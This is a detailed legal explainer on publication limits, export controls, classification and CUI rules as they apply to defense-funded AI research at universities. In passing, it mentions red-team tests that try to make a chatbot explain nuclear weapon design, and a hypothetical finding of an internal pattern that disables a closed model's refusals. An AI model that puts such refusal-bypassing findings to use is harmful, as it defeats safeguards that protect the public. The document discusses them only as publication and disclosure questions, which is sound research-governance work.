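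Under DARPA's terms, a subawardee's work may be fundamental even when the prime awardee's is not, and the reverse. The Department of Defense's page on DARPA's policy also repeats Carter's rule that certified fundamental research stays unrestricted in a subcontract. But DARPA makes the prime awardee responsible for explaining in the proposal which efforts are fundamental and why. The company may have little interest in the question, so the university should write the explanation and check that it appears in the final proposal.

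If the process works, the statement of work lists the university's study as a separate task. The contracting officer signs a determination that this task is fundamental research, and the contract records it. The company then cites the determination in its subcontract with the university. The university can post its interpretability paper without asking anyone, but the company still needs approval to describe its prototype.

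The usual danger is that the company passes down a clause by mistake. The disclosure clause requires the company to put "a similar requirement" in each subcontract, so its contracts office will probably copy the text automatically. If nobody has obtained a determination, the third exception does not protect the university. The same problem can arise if the company uses its own template, which may require approval for every release and omit the exceptions.

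The students might discover this only when their paper is ready. The clause requires the university, as a subcontractor, to send its request through the company, which is the prime contractor. The company then forwards the request to the contracting officer, who decides. The company may also want to check the paper for its own trade secrets. The university would breach its subcontract by posting the paper without approval, even though the paper contains only unclassified findings about public models.

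Permission to publish one paper would not cover the next. A lasting solution is a written determination that the university's task is fundamental research. The company, which holds the government contract, would have to request it, and the July 2026 guidance appears to require a modification that changes the statement of work. Deleting the clause from the subcontract without that determination might put the company in breach of its own contract. The determination is much easier to obtain before anyone signs.

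*Objectionable Clauses*, guidance from the University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA), describes the disclosure clause as a continuing problem for many universities. Louisiana Tech (2019) lists it among terms that may cause a project to lose the fundamental-research exemption, and suggests negotiating by showing that the university's portion is fundamental. This is good advice, but the university also needs to persuade the contracting officer, because the company's agreement alone does not satisfy the clause.

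The two organisations also have to keep their work separate. If the company sends the students the prototype's error rates for comparison, those figures fall outside the university's task and may be covered defense information. Including even one table of them could subject the whole paper to review. The students could use another public model for the comparison instead.

A university that is the prime awardee can face a similar problem. It might hire a company to supply a proprietary model, under terms that restrict what anyone can publish about the model. The university's own award would be unrestricted, but its paper could still need the company's permission.

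### Classification after the award

A written determination does not protect a project permanently. If new tasks are added to the statement of work, the contracting officer has to decide whether they are fundamental research too. DARPA also runs many programmes in phases, and a later phase may involve prototypes and restrictions that the first did not. DARPA chooses which teams continue to the next phase. If it drops a university or ends a programme early, it may keep paying PhD students and postdoctoral researchers on assistance awards for up to two semesters, but it does not promise the money.

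The agency can also classify the results. Executive Order 13526, of December 2009, sets four conditions. The decision must be made by an official with original classification authority, the power to classify information for the first time. The government must own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government. The information must fall into one of the order's categories. And the official must expect its disclosure to damage national security and be able to identify or describe the damage.

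A program manager who dislikes a paper often lacks this authority and would have to persuade someone who has it. The condition about ownership and control may also protect some university work. A study that the government buys under a contract is plainly produced for the government. Grant-funded work is less clear because a grant supports research for a public purpose, although an agency could argue that its funding is enough.

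The order's categories include weaknesses in systems related to national security, and scientific or technological matters related to national security. An error rate for the Army's vehicle classifier fits the first category well. A finding about a public classifier fits less easily, but an agency could try to classify it if the armed forces used the same model. Under the order, officials must not classify information if they have significant doubt about the need.

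The order forbids officials to classify "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". A study of how language models store facts should qualify. A robustness project with 6.2 funding has less protection because it is applied research, and even a basic result can lose this protection if it is clearly related to national security. A later president can replace the order, as Obama replaced his predecessor's, so a team facing classification should check which rules are in force.

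If contractors or grantees suspect that a finding should be classified, the order requires them to protect it and send it promptly to the appropriate agency, which then has 30 days to decide. A team that finds a serious weakness in a fielded system could use this procedure, and should not email the details to colleagues for advice.

If a university project were classified, students without clearances would lose access to their own results, and a university without approved facilities would have to stop the work or transfer it. An agency can do much less once the team has posted its preprint, because readers around the world may already have copies.

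Nuclear weapons are a special case because the Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as restricted from the moment it exists, even if no official has reviewed it and no public money paid for it. This could affect a robustness team that tests whether an attack makes a chatbot explain how to build a nuclear bomb. The team can usually publish the attack method, but it should get advice before it publishes or shares any of the chatbot's answers that look accurate.

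### Secrecy orders on patent applications

A patent application exposes research to a separate review. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office shows defense agencies any applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret and withhold the patent. Where the government has a property interest in the invention, the agency need only conclude that disclosure might cause harm. Federal funding usually gives the government at least a licence to use inventions from the project, so an agency could argue that the lower standard applies to our team.

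The secrecy order covers the invention as well as the patent application. The inventors may not disclose unpublished details to anyone who did not already know about the invention, so they could not post a paper on the same method. A written determination that the project is fundamental research would not override the order, because NSDD-189 makes an exception for statutes. Anyone who knowingly violates a secrecy order faces up to two years in prison.

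A secrecy order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it for as long as it considers secrecy necessary. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation. About 6,000 orders were in force in 2022, many of them renewed from earlier years, according to figures the Federation of American Scientists obtained. The total does not show how many concerned AI or came from universities.

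Most interpretability papers involve no patent application, so the risk of a secrecy order is small. It is greater when a university's licensing office wants to patent a new defense before the researchers publish. American law generally allows inventors to file within a year of making their work public, while most other countries require them to file first. If the team posts its paper before filing, it may lose foreign patent rights, but a secrecy order could then cover little beyond the details the paper left out. The researchers and the licensing office should decide whether to publish or file first while the paper is still a draft.

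## What export controls exempt and where foreign researchers stand

A funding agreement that lets the sponsor hold back a paper can also affect who may work on the research. Under export law, showing unpublished results to a foreign student in an American laboratory can count as exporting them, unless the fundamental-research exemption applies. Once the paper is public, a separate rule for published information usually takes it outside the controls, so the exemption is most useful in the months before a preprint appears.

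### Published information and fundamental research under the EAR

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the EAR. Section 734.7, in the August 2026 text of BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, exempts published information. Unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the EAR once somebody makes it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough. The section also exempts a manuscript, dataset or algorithm sent to co-authors or reviewers, including foreign ones, if the author intends it to become public when a journal or conference accepts it. Our robustness team could therefore email its draft and attack code to a co-author in Toronto before posting either.

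Section 734.8 covers work in progress. Technology or software that arises from fundamental research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. They meet the intent requirement if they are free to publish without restriction, so a professor who hopes to publish does not meet it if her sponsor can refuse. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, an older guide, says that a journal's rejection does not affect whether the research qualifies. The section does not require the work to take place at a university, so companies and non-profit groups can use it too.

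Researchers still count as free to publish under some kinds of prepublication review. A sponsor may check a draft solely to make sure it does not accidentally reveal proprietary information the sponsor supplied. A review solely to protect patent rights is also allowed if it delays the paper only temporarily. Scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centres can go through their employer's own review system. But the regulation lists a government sponsor's right to refuse permission to publish as an example of a "specific national security control", and a team that accepts such a control cannot rely on the exemption while it lasts.

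Results qualify for the exemption again once the researchers have satisfied every such control and are free to publish. A team working under the Pentagon's disclosure clause could post an approved paper without worrying about the EAR, but the exemption would not have covered its months of work before the approval. A general reference to the export laws, or a reminder that the government can classify research, does not count as a specific control. Universities that receive a clause that only restates their duty to obey export law can cite this note.

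### The narrower exemption in the ITAR

The State Department's rules matter when research concerns military systems. Their definition of "public domain" in section 120.34 (Code of Federal Regulations, *Public domain*, as of 2026) exempts fundamental research only at "accredited institutions of higher learning in the U.S." A non-profit laboratory that tests the Army's vehicle classifier cannot use this exemption, even if it publishes its work openly.

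| | EAR, sections 734.7 and 734.8 | ITAR, section 120.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Any researcher, including one at a company or non-profit | Accredited universities and colleges in the United States |
| What the exemption covers | Technology and software | "Information", with no mention of software |
| Intent to publish | The researchers must be free to publish | Researchers must ordinarily publish and share such results |
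| Compatible prepublication reviews | Checks for patents or the sponsor's proprietary information, and federal employers' own systems | None listed |
| Accepted restrictions that end it | Proprietary or national security restrictions, until they expire | Other restrictions on publication and, in federally funded work, specific access and dissemination controls |

A 30-day patent review does not forfeit the fundamental-research exemption under the EAR, but a university doing ITAR-related work has no equivalent text to cite. It could argue that a short delay is not a restriction on publication. Many research offices would accept that argument, though they would be relying on custom.

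Lawyers and administrators also disagree about whether the exemption covers unpublished results. The definition of public domain begins with information "which is published", and University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* infers that unpublished results may not be in the public domain until the responsible agency approves their release. In 2014, AUECO, an association of university export control officers, described a common, more generous interpretation that places research results as such outside the ITAR. The generous reading fits the text better, because if only published results qualified, the fundamental-research provision would add little to the provisions on libraries, patents and open conferences. A cautious research office may still follow the strict reading, because mistakes with military data can lead to prosecution.

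The ITAR are also stricter than the EAR about publication. One route into the public domain under the ITAR is unlimited release "after approval by the cognizant U.S. government department or agency", so a researcher who posts controlled military data without permission can't assume that the controls no longer apply. The EAR have no general requirement for such approval.

### What stays controlled

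The exemption applies only to information, according to the University of South Florida's *Basic Info*, so equipment stays under the ordinary rules. A team may publish everything it learned with a controlled thermal camera and still need a licence to ship the camera to a partner in Singapore.

Using someone else's controlled material for fundamental research does not make that material exempt. If the Army lends a team its vehicle classifier for a robustness study, the classifier and its documentation keep whatever controls they had. The study's results might qualify for the exemption, but a foreign student could still need a licence to handle the classifier.

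A side agreement can end the exemption too. Suppose the team's award leaves it free to publish, but the professor signs a letter promising a software company to keep the attack code confidential. Under section 734.8, results become subject to the EAR once a researcher, institution or company decides to keep them restricted or proprietary. The university's export office may not know about the letter and may keep telling foreign students that the project is open.

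A team that loses the exemption does not always need a licence, because BIS distinguishes between being "subject to the EAR" and needing permission to export. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the Commerce Control List are labelled EAR99, and researchers can share most of them without a licence unless an embargo, a restricted recipient or a prohibited use is involved. Code that fools a public image classifier would probably be EAR99. Some tools for breaking into computers are on the list, so a team attacking AI agents has more reason to check its code.

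### Deemed exports

Under Section 734.13, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A release can be a conversation, an email or a look at a screen that reveals the technology. "Foreign persons" under these rules include most international doctoral students but exclude U.S. permanent residents and people with refugee or asylum status.

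The EAR definition covers source code but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. A foreign student might therefore be allowed to run a controlled program but not to read its source code, and such access would be of little use for interpretability research.

The ITAR are stricter about nationality. The State Department considers every country where the person has held citizenship or holds permanent residency, so a Canadian student born in China may face the restrictions on both countries. UT Martin's *Licenses and Exclusions* lists an ITAR exemption for full-time regular employees of a university, but it rarely helps a doctoral student. According to the same guide, an export licence takes two or three months or more, and the government may refuse it or attach conditions. Researchers have to stop or change the affected work in the meantime, so a student could lose most of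 a semester waiting to see one dataset.

### United States v. Roth

J. Reece Roth, a University of Tennessee professor and an expert on plasmas (electrically charged gases), went to prison over a case of this kind. A Knoxville company, Atmospheric Glow Technologies, had an Air Force contract to develop plasma devices for controlling the flight of military drones, and the university did part of the work as a subcontractor. Roth and his partner at the company knew that some of the data were export-controlled, so they planned to give those data to an American graduate student and have Xin Dai, a Chinese graduate student, work on the rest. The separation broke down, and Dai gained access to project reports containing controlled data.

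In 2006 Roth went to China to lecture. The university's export control officer had warned him that the project was controlled, but he took project material with him and had a paper containing more of it emailed to him there. A jury convicted him in 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and exporting defense articles and services without a licence, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan, upheld the convictions in *United States v. Roth* (2011). The court rejected Roth's argument that data from the testing stage were not yet defense articles, because the data concerned technology for military drones. It also held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the data were on the government's list of military items. The officer's warning was strong evidence that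 he knew his conduct was unlawful.

Roth's arrangement closely resembles the earlier example of a university working on a company's drone prototype. Working on a campus did not protect him. His plan to divide the work by nationality also failed to protect him, because the students shared reports. An AI team that tried the same division would have to keep separate code repositories and chat channels, and exclude some members from group meetings. The jury convicted Roth of a crime that requires more than an honest mistake about a complicated rule, but the State Department can impose civil penalties without proving that anyone meant to break the law.

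### Published code, open weights and closed weights

Most safety research on public models easily fits these rules. Code and modified model weights count as published if an interpretability team posts them where anyone can download and share them. The team does not have to settle whether weights are "software" or "technology", because section 734.7 covers both. Weights may not qualify if people must apply for approval to get them, or if the licence forbids passing them on, even if the developer calls the model open.

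Under exceptions to Section 734.7, published encryption software remains subject to the EAR unless it meets further conditions. This could affect a team that releases its own cryptography code for protecting training data. Since 2016, Commerce has also decided that computer files a machine can use directly to make certain firearms should stay controlled after someone posts them online.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the last days of the Biden administration, created a short-lived control on closed model weights, listed as ECCN 4E091 on the Commerce Control List. It covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains, and did not cover open-weight models. Exporting the covered weights to any country would have required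 a licence. BIS focused on weights because developers often publish a model's design, or rivals can work it out, while training new weights takes enormous computing power.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had not completed the steps needed to remove it. Many people had taken the announcement to mean that the rule was gone. The August 2026 text of the regulations still included a companion provision on weights produced abroad.

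The control ended on 19 November 2026, when a new rule on advanced chips took effect. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule formally rescinded the 2025 framework and removed both ECCN 4E091 and the companion provision. A team borrowing a very large closed model no longer has to check whether the model crosses the 10^26 threshold. But because the weights are unpublished and in the United States, they remain subject to the EAR, including its rules on embargoes and prohibited uses. The new rule is interim, and Commerce is taking comments on it for 60 days.

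That rule tightens controls on data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not in itself an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule does not appear to target a Chinese student running experiments on her American university's computers, but a university that rents capacity to a Chinese company should seek advice.

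### A foreign student and a closed model

Suppose a doctoral student from China, in the United States on a student visa, wants to find out which internal features make a company's closed chatbot refuse dangerous requests. The company will lend the university the weights if she and her supervisor sign a confidentiality agreement. A Defense Department grant pays her salary and puts no limits on publication.

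The university needs to treat the weights separately from her findings, because they are the company's unpublished property and lending them for fundamental research doesn't exempt them. If she can inspect the weights or the source code that runs them, the university should assume the company is releasing technology to China. The export office then has to ask the company how it classifies the model. Now that ECCN 4E091 is gone, an ordinary commercial chatbot probably won't need a licence. If the company has adapted the model to help aim weapons, the ITAR may apply, and the State Department's policy is to deny licences for China.

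Whether her findings are subject to the EAR depends on the wording of the agreement. If the company may review her draft only to remove confidential information that it supplied, section 734.8 treats the findings as intended for publication. If the company can veto any paper about the model, she is not free to publish, and the findings are subject to the EAR until it gives up the veto, even though the defense grant does not restrict publication.

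Even the milder agreement leaves it unclear what she may publish. Suppose she discovers a pattern of numbers inside the model that controls whether it refuses requests. The pattern looks like a research result because she found it, but she calculated it from the company's secret weights, and the company may say that publishing it reveals what it supplied. The regulation does not settle where furnished information ends and a finding begins, so the agreement should, for example by listing the weights, training data and system design as confidential and letting the authors publish measurements of the model's behaviour and internal features.

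She may also find that the pattern lets anyone switch the refusals off. The company will want time to repair the model, and responsible researchers would usually agree. But section 734.8 does not include a delay for repairs among the reviews it lists as compatible. It is safer for the authors to set the delay themselves, with a fixed end date, and keep the right to publish. They could then argue that they always intended to release the result. A contract that bars publication until the company is satisfied would greatly weaken that argument.

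### Reviews for foreign influence

A separate set of checks covers researchers' relationships with foreign governments and institutions. In June 2023 Heidi Shyu, then the Pentagon's research chief, issued a policy called *Countering Unwanted Foreign Influence in Department-Funded Research at Institutions of Higher Education*. It required officials to review every fundamental-research proposal they had selected on technical merit, looking for conflicts of interest and commitment, such as a professor's undisclosed second job abroad.

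The review covers people who contribute substantially to the research and whom the agency designates, usually the principal investigator and other senior or key personnel. A doctoral student is normally not covered unless the proposal names her as one of them. Passing the review does not settle a researcher's position under export law. A Chinese citizen with no foreign funding might raise no concern about influence and still need a licence to read controlled source code. An American professor could read the same code without a licence but fail the review because of a contract with a university in Wuhan.

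The department revised its decision matrix in May 2025 and replaced that version in 2026. The matrix sorts foreign ties into those that rule out an award, those that require the university to reduce the risk, and those that need no action. The clearest ground for refusal is taking part in a malign foreign talent recruitment programme. Federal law defines these as programmes that are linked to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or certain listed institutions and that offer pay or other rewards for improper conduct, such as transferring intellectual property without permission or hiding the arrangement. The 2023 policy also barred awards to universities hosting a Confucius Institute, a Chinese-funded language and culture centre, unless they had a waiver.

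The department can also reject a proposal because of a researcher's foreign funding or post at a listed institution, but it may first let the university address the problem. The researcher might give up the post, report more often on outside activities, or leave the project. Officials can reject the proposal if the university will not agree to adequate measures or if no measures would work. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 says research-security measures must not discriminate by race, ethnicity or national origin, so a researcher's birthplace should not decide the outcome.

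### Limits on who may take part

A sponsor can also ask for a team without foreign nationals. AI Forge, a defense programme, has its own citizenship terms. A university that agrees to such a limit may endanger the exemption even when everyone remains free to publish, though this is disputed.

LBNL's *Fundamental Research Exclusion Exemption*, guidance for scientists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, sets out the strict view that the exemption applies only if researchers accept no citizenship-based restrictions on the team. The definition in section 734.8 gives this view some support, because it requires that researchers have not accepted "restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons" and does not limit this to restrictions on publishing.

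But a note to the same section supports the opposite reading. It names limits on non-citizens' participation as a national security control, and provides that federally funded results still qualify if the researchers have satisfied all such controls and are free to publish. On this reading, a team's project is exempt if the team keeps to its citizenship limit and posts its papers without needing approval. If a member breaches the limit by showing the work to a foreign student, the team has not satisfied the control and cannot claim the exemption for that disclosure. This is the better reading of the EAR because the note is more specific than the definition.

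The strict view is stronger under the ITAR, where federally funded university research does not qualify if "specific access and dissemination controls" protect the resulting information. A citizenship limit plainly controls access to the project. The university can reply that the phrase also requires a control on dissemination, and that the limit does not protect the results if the team may publish them at once. A prosecutor could answer that the limit protects the results until they are published. No court seems to have settled the point.

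The effect on the team may be small at first, because a group of only citizens makes no deemed exports among its own members. The risk arises when one of them presents unpublished work at a departmental seminar or asks a foreign colleague for help with the code. A university that relied on the generous reading would have to defend it after the disclosure.

It is also unclear how to classify some restrictions that result from foreign-influence reviews. Removing one professor over an undisclosed contract appears to resolve a conflict of interest, and the department still calls the projects it reviews fundamental research. A term that excludes everyone with ties to a listed university is harder to classify, because the note on national security controls also mentions "other categories of persons".

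The contracting officer's written determination settles whether the Pentagon's disclosure clause applies, but only BIS can decide whether an item is subject to the EAR. A university facing a participation limit should therefore ask the sponsor to remove it or confine it to a separate task that uses sensitive data. If the sponsor refuses, the export office can determine the export classification of the expected results. For EAR99 work on public models, the dispute over the exemption may matter little in practice.

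### Publishing code and the First Amendment

The constitutional argument for publishing code comes mainly from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. The Commerce Department later took over the export rules for encryption source code. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel in California ruled 2–1 that those rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and applicants no adequate way to challenge a refusal in court.

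The victory stopped being a precedent when the appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the larger panel could do so. A district court dismissed what remained of the case in 2003, after the government indicated that it did not plan to enforce the rules against Bernstein's activities.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but said national security interests could still justify some regulation. Commerce had since relaxed its rules, so the court returned the case to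 the trial judge to consider them, without deciding whether the licence requirement was constitutional. The regulations still treat printed encryption code differently from the same code in electronic form.

These cases help a team that wants to post readable attack code, especially with a paper that explains it, more than a team that wants to release weights. People read source code to learn how a program works, but nobody learns much by reading a model's billions of weights. An interpretability researcher could reply that her field extracts ideas from the weights, and that colleagues need them to check her claims. No appeals court appears to have ruled on that argument.

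Bernstein and Junger also wanted to publish their own work, and neither had accepted a defense contract that restricted publication. A professor who signs an approval clause has agreed to the kind of limit Bernstein was fighting, so she would have to argue that the clause is an unconstitutional condition on the funding. Both men wanted to publish to everyone, and a court might be less sympathetic to a researcher who claims a right to show controlled source code privately to one foreign student.

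## When controlled unclassified information rules reach a university project

A team can comply with export law and still be barred from posting a result because an agency has marked the result, or the data behind it, as CUI. CUI is unclassified, so this seems to contradict NSDD-189, which relies on classification for control. The National Academies wrote in 2023 that introducing CUI "has blurred the lines".

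### How the Pentagon reconciles the two policies

Two senior officials wrote in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Clarifying Guidance for Marking and Handling Controlled Technical Information* (2021) that fundamental research "by definition cannot involve any covered defense information". On this view the policies never conflict, because a project, or any part of one, that produces CUI is not fundamental research.

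This works in principle, but an official could mark an awkward finding as CUI and then conclude that the work had never been fundamental. The memorandum makes that harder by allowing only the senior officials who received Carter's 2010 memorandum to decide whether research is fundamental. They must decide before the programme starts and may not delegate the decision further. The memorandum also states that results of other research "do not always qualify as CUI", so a paper that loses the fundamental-research label is not automatically controlled.

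The Pentagon could also answer that Carter allowed restrictions required by regulation, and the kind of CUI most likely to affect AI research appears to be based mainly on the Pentagon's purchasing regulation. A university could reply that Reagan made an exception only for statutes, but that argument would be as hard to enforce as any other that relies on NSDD-189.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is, in effect, the middle category that the Corson panel wanted and Reagan left out, but without the panel's time limit or the university's right to publish. The agency decides when to lift a CUI marking.

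### From the 2010 order to a marked page

President Obama created the system in Executive Order 13556, published in the Federal Register as *Controlled Unclassified Information* (2010). Advocates of open government praised the order. According to the Center for Effective Government's *New Executive Order Reforms Controlled Unclassified Information*, a 2009 report had found more than 100 ad hoc categories of sensitive information across the government, many without a clear public definition. The order was meant to replace them with one public list.

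The detailed rules came in 2016 as Part 2002 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), in its June 2026 text, puts the National Archives in charge of the programme and of a public registry of permitted categories. The rules bind agencies directly but apply to a university only through an agreement, such as a grant or contract.

Part 2002 also excludes information that an outside organisation keeps in its own systems, if the information did not come from an agency and was not created for one. As with classification, a team with a grant has a better claim to this exception than a team with a procurement contract.

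The Defense Department applies the rules for controlled unclassified information (CUI) through Instruction 5200.48, in force since 6 March 2020. According to *CUI Information*, from the Pentagon's technical information centre (DTIC), "CUI" must appear at the top and bottom of every page of a marked document. A box on the cover must identify who marked the document and why, so a researcher knows whom to ask.

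Controlled technical information, the category that matters most for AI, covers technical information "with military or space application" that is subject to controls on its use or release. The 2021 memorandum's examples range from weapon drawings to software, data sets and studies that someone could adapt to design or operate military equipment. Read broadly, these examples could include much of computer vision. But the definition excludes information that is lawfully public without restrictions, so an agency cannot use it to control a published attack or a model that anyone can download.

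Controlled technical information also needs a distribution statement, under a separate Pentagon instruction, 5230.24.

| Statement | Who may receive the document |
|---|---|
| A | Anyone, because the department has approved public release |
| B | United States government agencies |
| C | United States government agencies and their contractors |
| D | The Defense Department and its United States contractors |
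| E | The Defense Department only |
| F | Only people whom the responsible defense office approves |

Information counts as controlled technical information only if it would meet the criteria for one of distribution statements B to F. A team that receives a data set with Statement D should therefore assume it is handling CUI, even if the data set has no CUI marking.

### Who may apply a marking, and how to challenge it

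Under Part 2002, an "authorized holder", meaning a person or organisation with permission to designate or handle CUI, may designate information as CUI. A contractor may therefore end up applying markings on an agency's instructions. But the information must fit a category in the registry. Each category must rest on a law, regulation or government-wide policy that requires or specifically permits the control, and an agency's general power to assess risks and make decisions is not enough.

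A program manager's feeling that a robustness paper is sensitive is not a basis for marking it as CUI. Part 2002 also voids markings from outside the CUI system, so the improvised stamps of the 1980s would be invalid. Agencies may not use CUI to hide incompetence or avoid embarrassment. If the Army's vehicle classifier performs badly, the Army may not mark its error rate as CUI to avoid embarrassment, although the rate's military value may well be a reason to do so.

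A researcher who thinks a marking is wrong should notify the agency that sent the information. The agency must:

- acknowledge the challenge and give an expected timetable;
- let the researcher explain why the marking is wrong;
- name a contact for the official who will decide;
- allow anonymous challenges and protect challengers from retaliation.

If the researcher disagrees with the answer, she can ask the National Archives' Information Security Oversight Office to resolve the dispute. A further appeal goes to the president through the White House budget office. This procedure is better than anything NSDD-189 offers, but slow for a field that publishes in preprints. Part 2002 sets no deadline for a decision, and the team must keep protecting the information in the meantime. The rules also give researchers no right they could enforce in court.

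An authorized holder who accepts that the marking was right can also ask the agency to remove it because the need has passed. Agencies should lift controls "as soon as practicable" and, where they can, mark the document with a date or event that ends the control. Lifting the control does not by itself authorize publication, so a team under an approval clause would still need the sponsor's permission. A leak does not lift the control, so the team can't print a restricted image in a paper even if it has appeared on a public website without authorization.

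### What the team must do once it holds CUI

A defense contract that involves CUI normally includes DFARS clause 252.204-7012, on safeguarding covered defense information. The clause requires the contractor to protect its computer systems, report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it, and pass the same duties to subcontractors that handle the information. The team might then have both this clause, which governs where it keeps the imagery, and the disclosure clause, which governs what it may release.

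For most university systems, the security standard is Special Publication 800-171 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Pentagon enforces the second revision, which has 110 requirements on matters such as who can log in, how the system records their activity, and how it encrypts data. Some would be awkward for a machine-learning group, which could not put restricted images on an ordinary shared computing cluster, or paste an error log containing controlled unclassified information into a commercial chatbot that the university had not approved for it.

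Federal contract information has lighter requirements than CUI. It is information not intended for public release that the government provides, or a contractor generates for the government, under a contract, such as an internal progress report. A government-wide clause, FAR 52.204-21, requires only 15 basic safeguards for it, including passwords and protection against malicious software. Findings that the team is free to publish should not count as federal contract information, though its unpublished correspondence with the sponsor might. The presence of this clause in a contract is no reason to conclude that the research is CUI.

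The Pentagon uses the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check that contractors meet these standards. CU Boulder's *CMMC Requirements* describes the levels, but it predates a suspension that changed how the Pentagon applies them.

| Level | Information covered | Security requirements | Who checks | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15 basic safeguards | The contractor, every year | In force |
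| 2 | CUI | The 110 in SP 800-171 | The contractor or, for some contracts, an outside assessor | Self-assessment in force, outside assessment suspended |
| 3 | High-value CUI | Level 2 plus 24 more | The Defense Department | Suspended |

The department planned to introduce the CMMC requirements in four phases. From 10 November 2025, a university had to have completed a self-assessment to compete for some research contracts, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *DFARS Changes to Integrate CMMC Requirements Effective November 10* (2025). Outside assessments for Level 2 were to start on 10 November 2026, followed by Level 3 in 2027 and full use in 2028, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026).

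On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended all the later CMMC phases. It put them "in abeyance until further notice" and told contracting officers to remove the requirement for outside assessments from solicitations, according to the National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026). The requirement is to be removed from existing contracts at the next option period or routine modification, so a university may still find it in a contract it has already signed. The safeguarding clause and the 110 requirements remain in force.

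A task force had 60 days to review the programme. By late October it had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), and the pause was still in effect in mid-November.

CU Boulder tells its researchers that Level 2 or 3 may indicate a project is not fundamental research, because both levels concern CUI. A team that finds Level 2 in a solicitation should ask what CUI the sponsor expects before writing a proposal that depends on publishing the results.

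### What officials told the universities

University associations tried to settle whether the CMMC rules would apply to fundamental research while the Pentagon was still writing them. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, commented on the draft with AAU, COGR and two others. They applauded the department's treatment of fundamental research. EDUCAUSE Review's *CMMC Program Rule Finalized* (2024) called the final rule "a significant victory" because, on its reading, the requirements essentially do not apply to such research.

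The exemption is conditional. COGR's *CMMC Overview* (2025) says that fundamental research will generally fall outside CMMC, but it points universities to the department's reply to comments in the final rule. There, the department wrote that when it determines that research meets the definition of CUI, the safeguarding clause will apply "regardless of whether the contractor's work is fundamental research".

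That is hard to reconcile with the 2021 memorandum, under which such a project could not exist. The officials were probably addressing different stages of a project. The memorandum covers how to label a project at the start, while the reply covers CUI that turns up after the project has been labelled. In practice, a team can rely on the contracting officer's written determination until CUI appears, and then has to protect the CUI regardless of the determination.

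Civilian agencies may eventually use similar terms. In January 2025 the government proposed a single CUI rule for all federal purchasing, under which an agency would list the CUI in a contract on a standard form. Universities could then see before signing whether the agency expected any CUI. The government does not appear to have issued a final rule, so defense contracts still depend on the Pentagon's own clauses.

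### A robustness test on military imagery

Suppose our robustness team has a Pentagon contract to test another group's published training method that makes image classifiers harder to fool. The Army supplies drone photographs of vehicles, marked as CUI with Statement D, and the team measures how well the method works on them. The classifier is a public model.

| Part of the project | Publish or review? | Why |
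|---|---|---|
| The published defense and the general test method | Publish | The defense is already public, and the method does not depend on the Army's photographs |
| Code written and tested on public images | Publish, after checking the files | Comments, file names or settings might describe the restricted data |
| A classifier trained on the Army's photographs | Review | Models can memorise training images, and the weights may be useful for a military system |
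| Aggregate scores on the Army's photographs | Review | They show how well the defense works under military conditions |
| Individual failures and descriptions of them | Review, and expect a refusal | They show an enemy what to imitate |

The aggregate scores are the hardest to judge. Readers can learn little about any one photograph from an average over thousands, and the classifier is not a fielded system. The Army might reasonably release a statement that the defense worked about as well on these photographs as on public images. It would have more reason to withhold a table broken down by vehicle, altitude and weather. If the Army were to field the same classifier, even the average would describe the performance of a military system. Before the experiments begin, the team should ask the sponsor which kinds of figures it would release.

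Failure cases are more clearly sensitive. Cropping a photograph or redrawing it as a diagram would not solve the problem, because Part 2002 treats restating or paraphrasing CUI in a new document as re-using it. A sentence saying that the defense fails on vehicles under netting at dusk could be as useful to an enemy as the photograph. The Army might classify the weakness if it affects a fielded system.

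The team can keep most of its work open by splitting the project into two tasks. In the first, researchers develop the method and code using public aerial photographs and ordinary university computers, and any student can take part. In the second, they run the finished code on the Army's photographs inside a secure system that only authorised people can use. The contract can then record the first task as fundamental research and the second as controlled.

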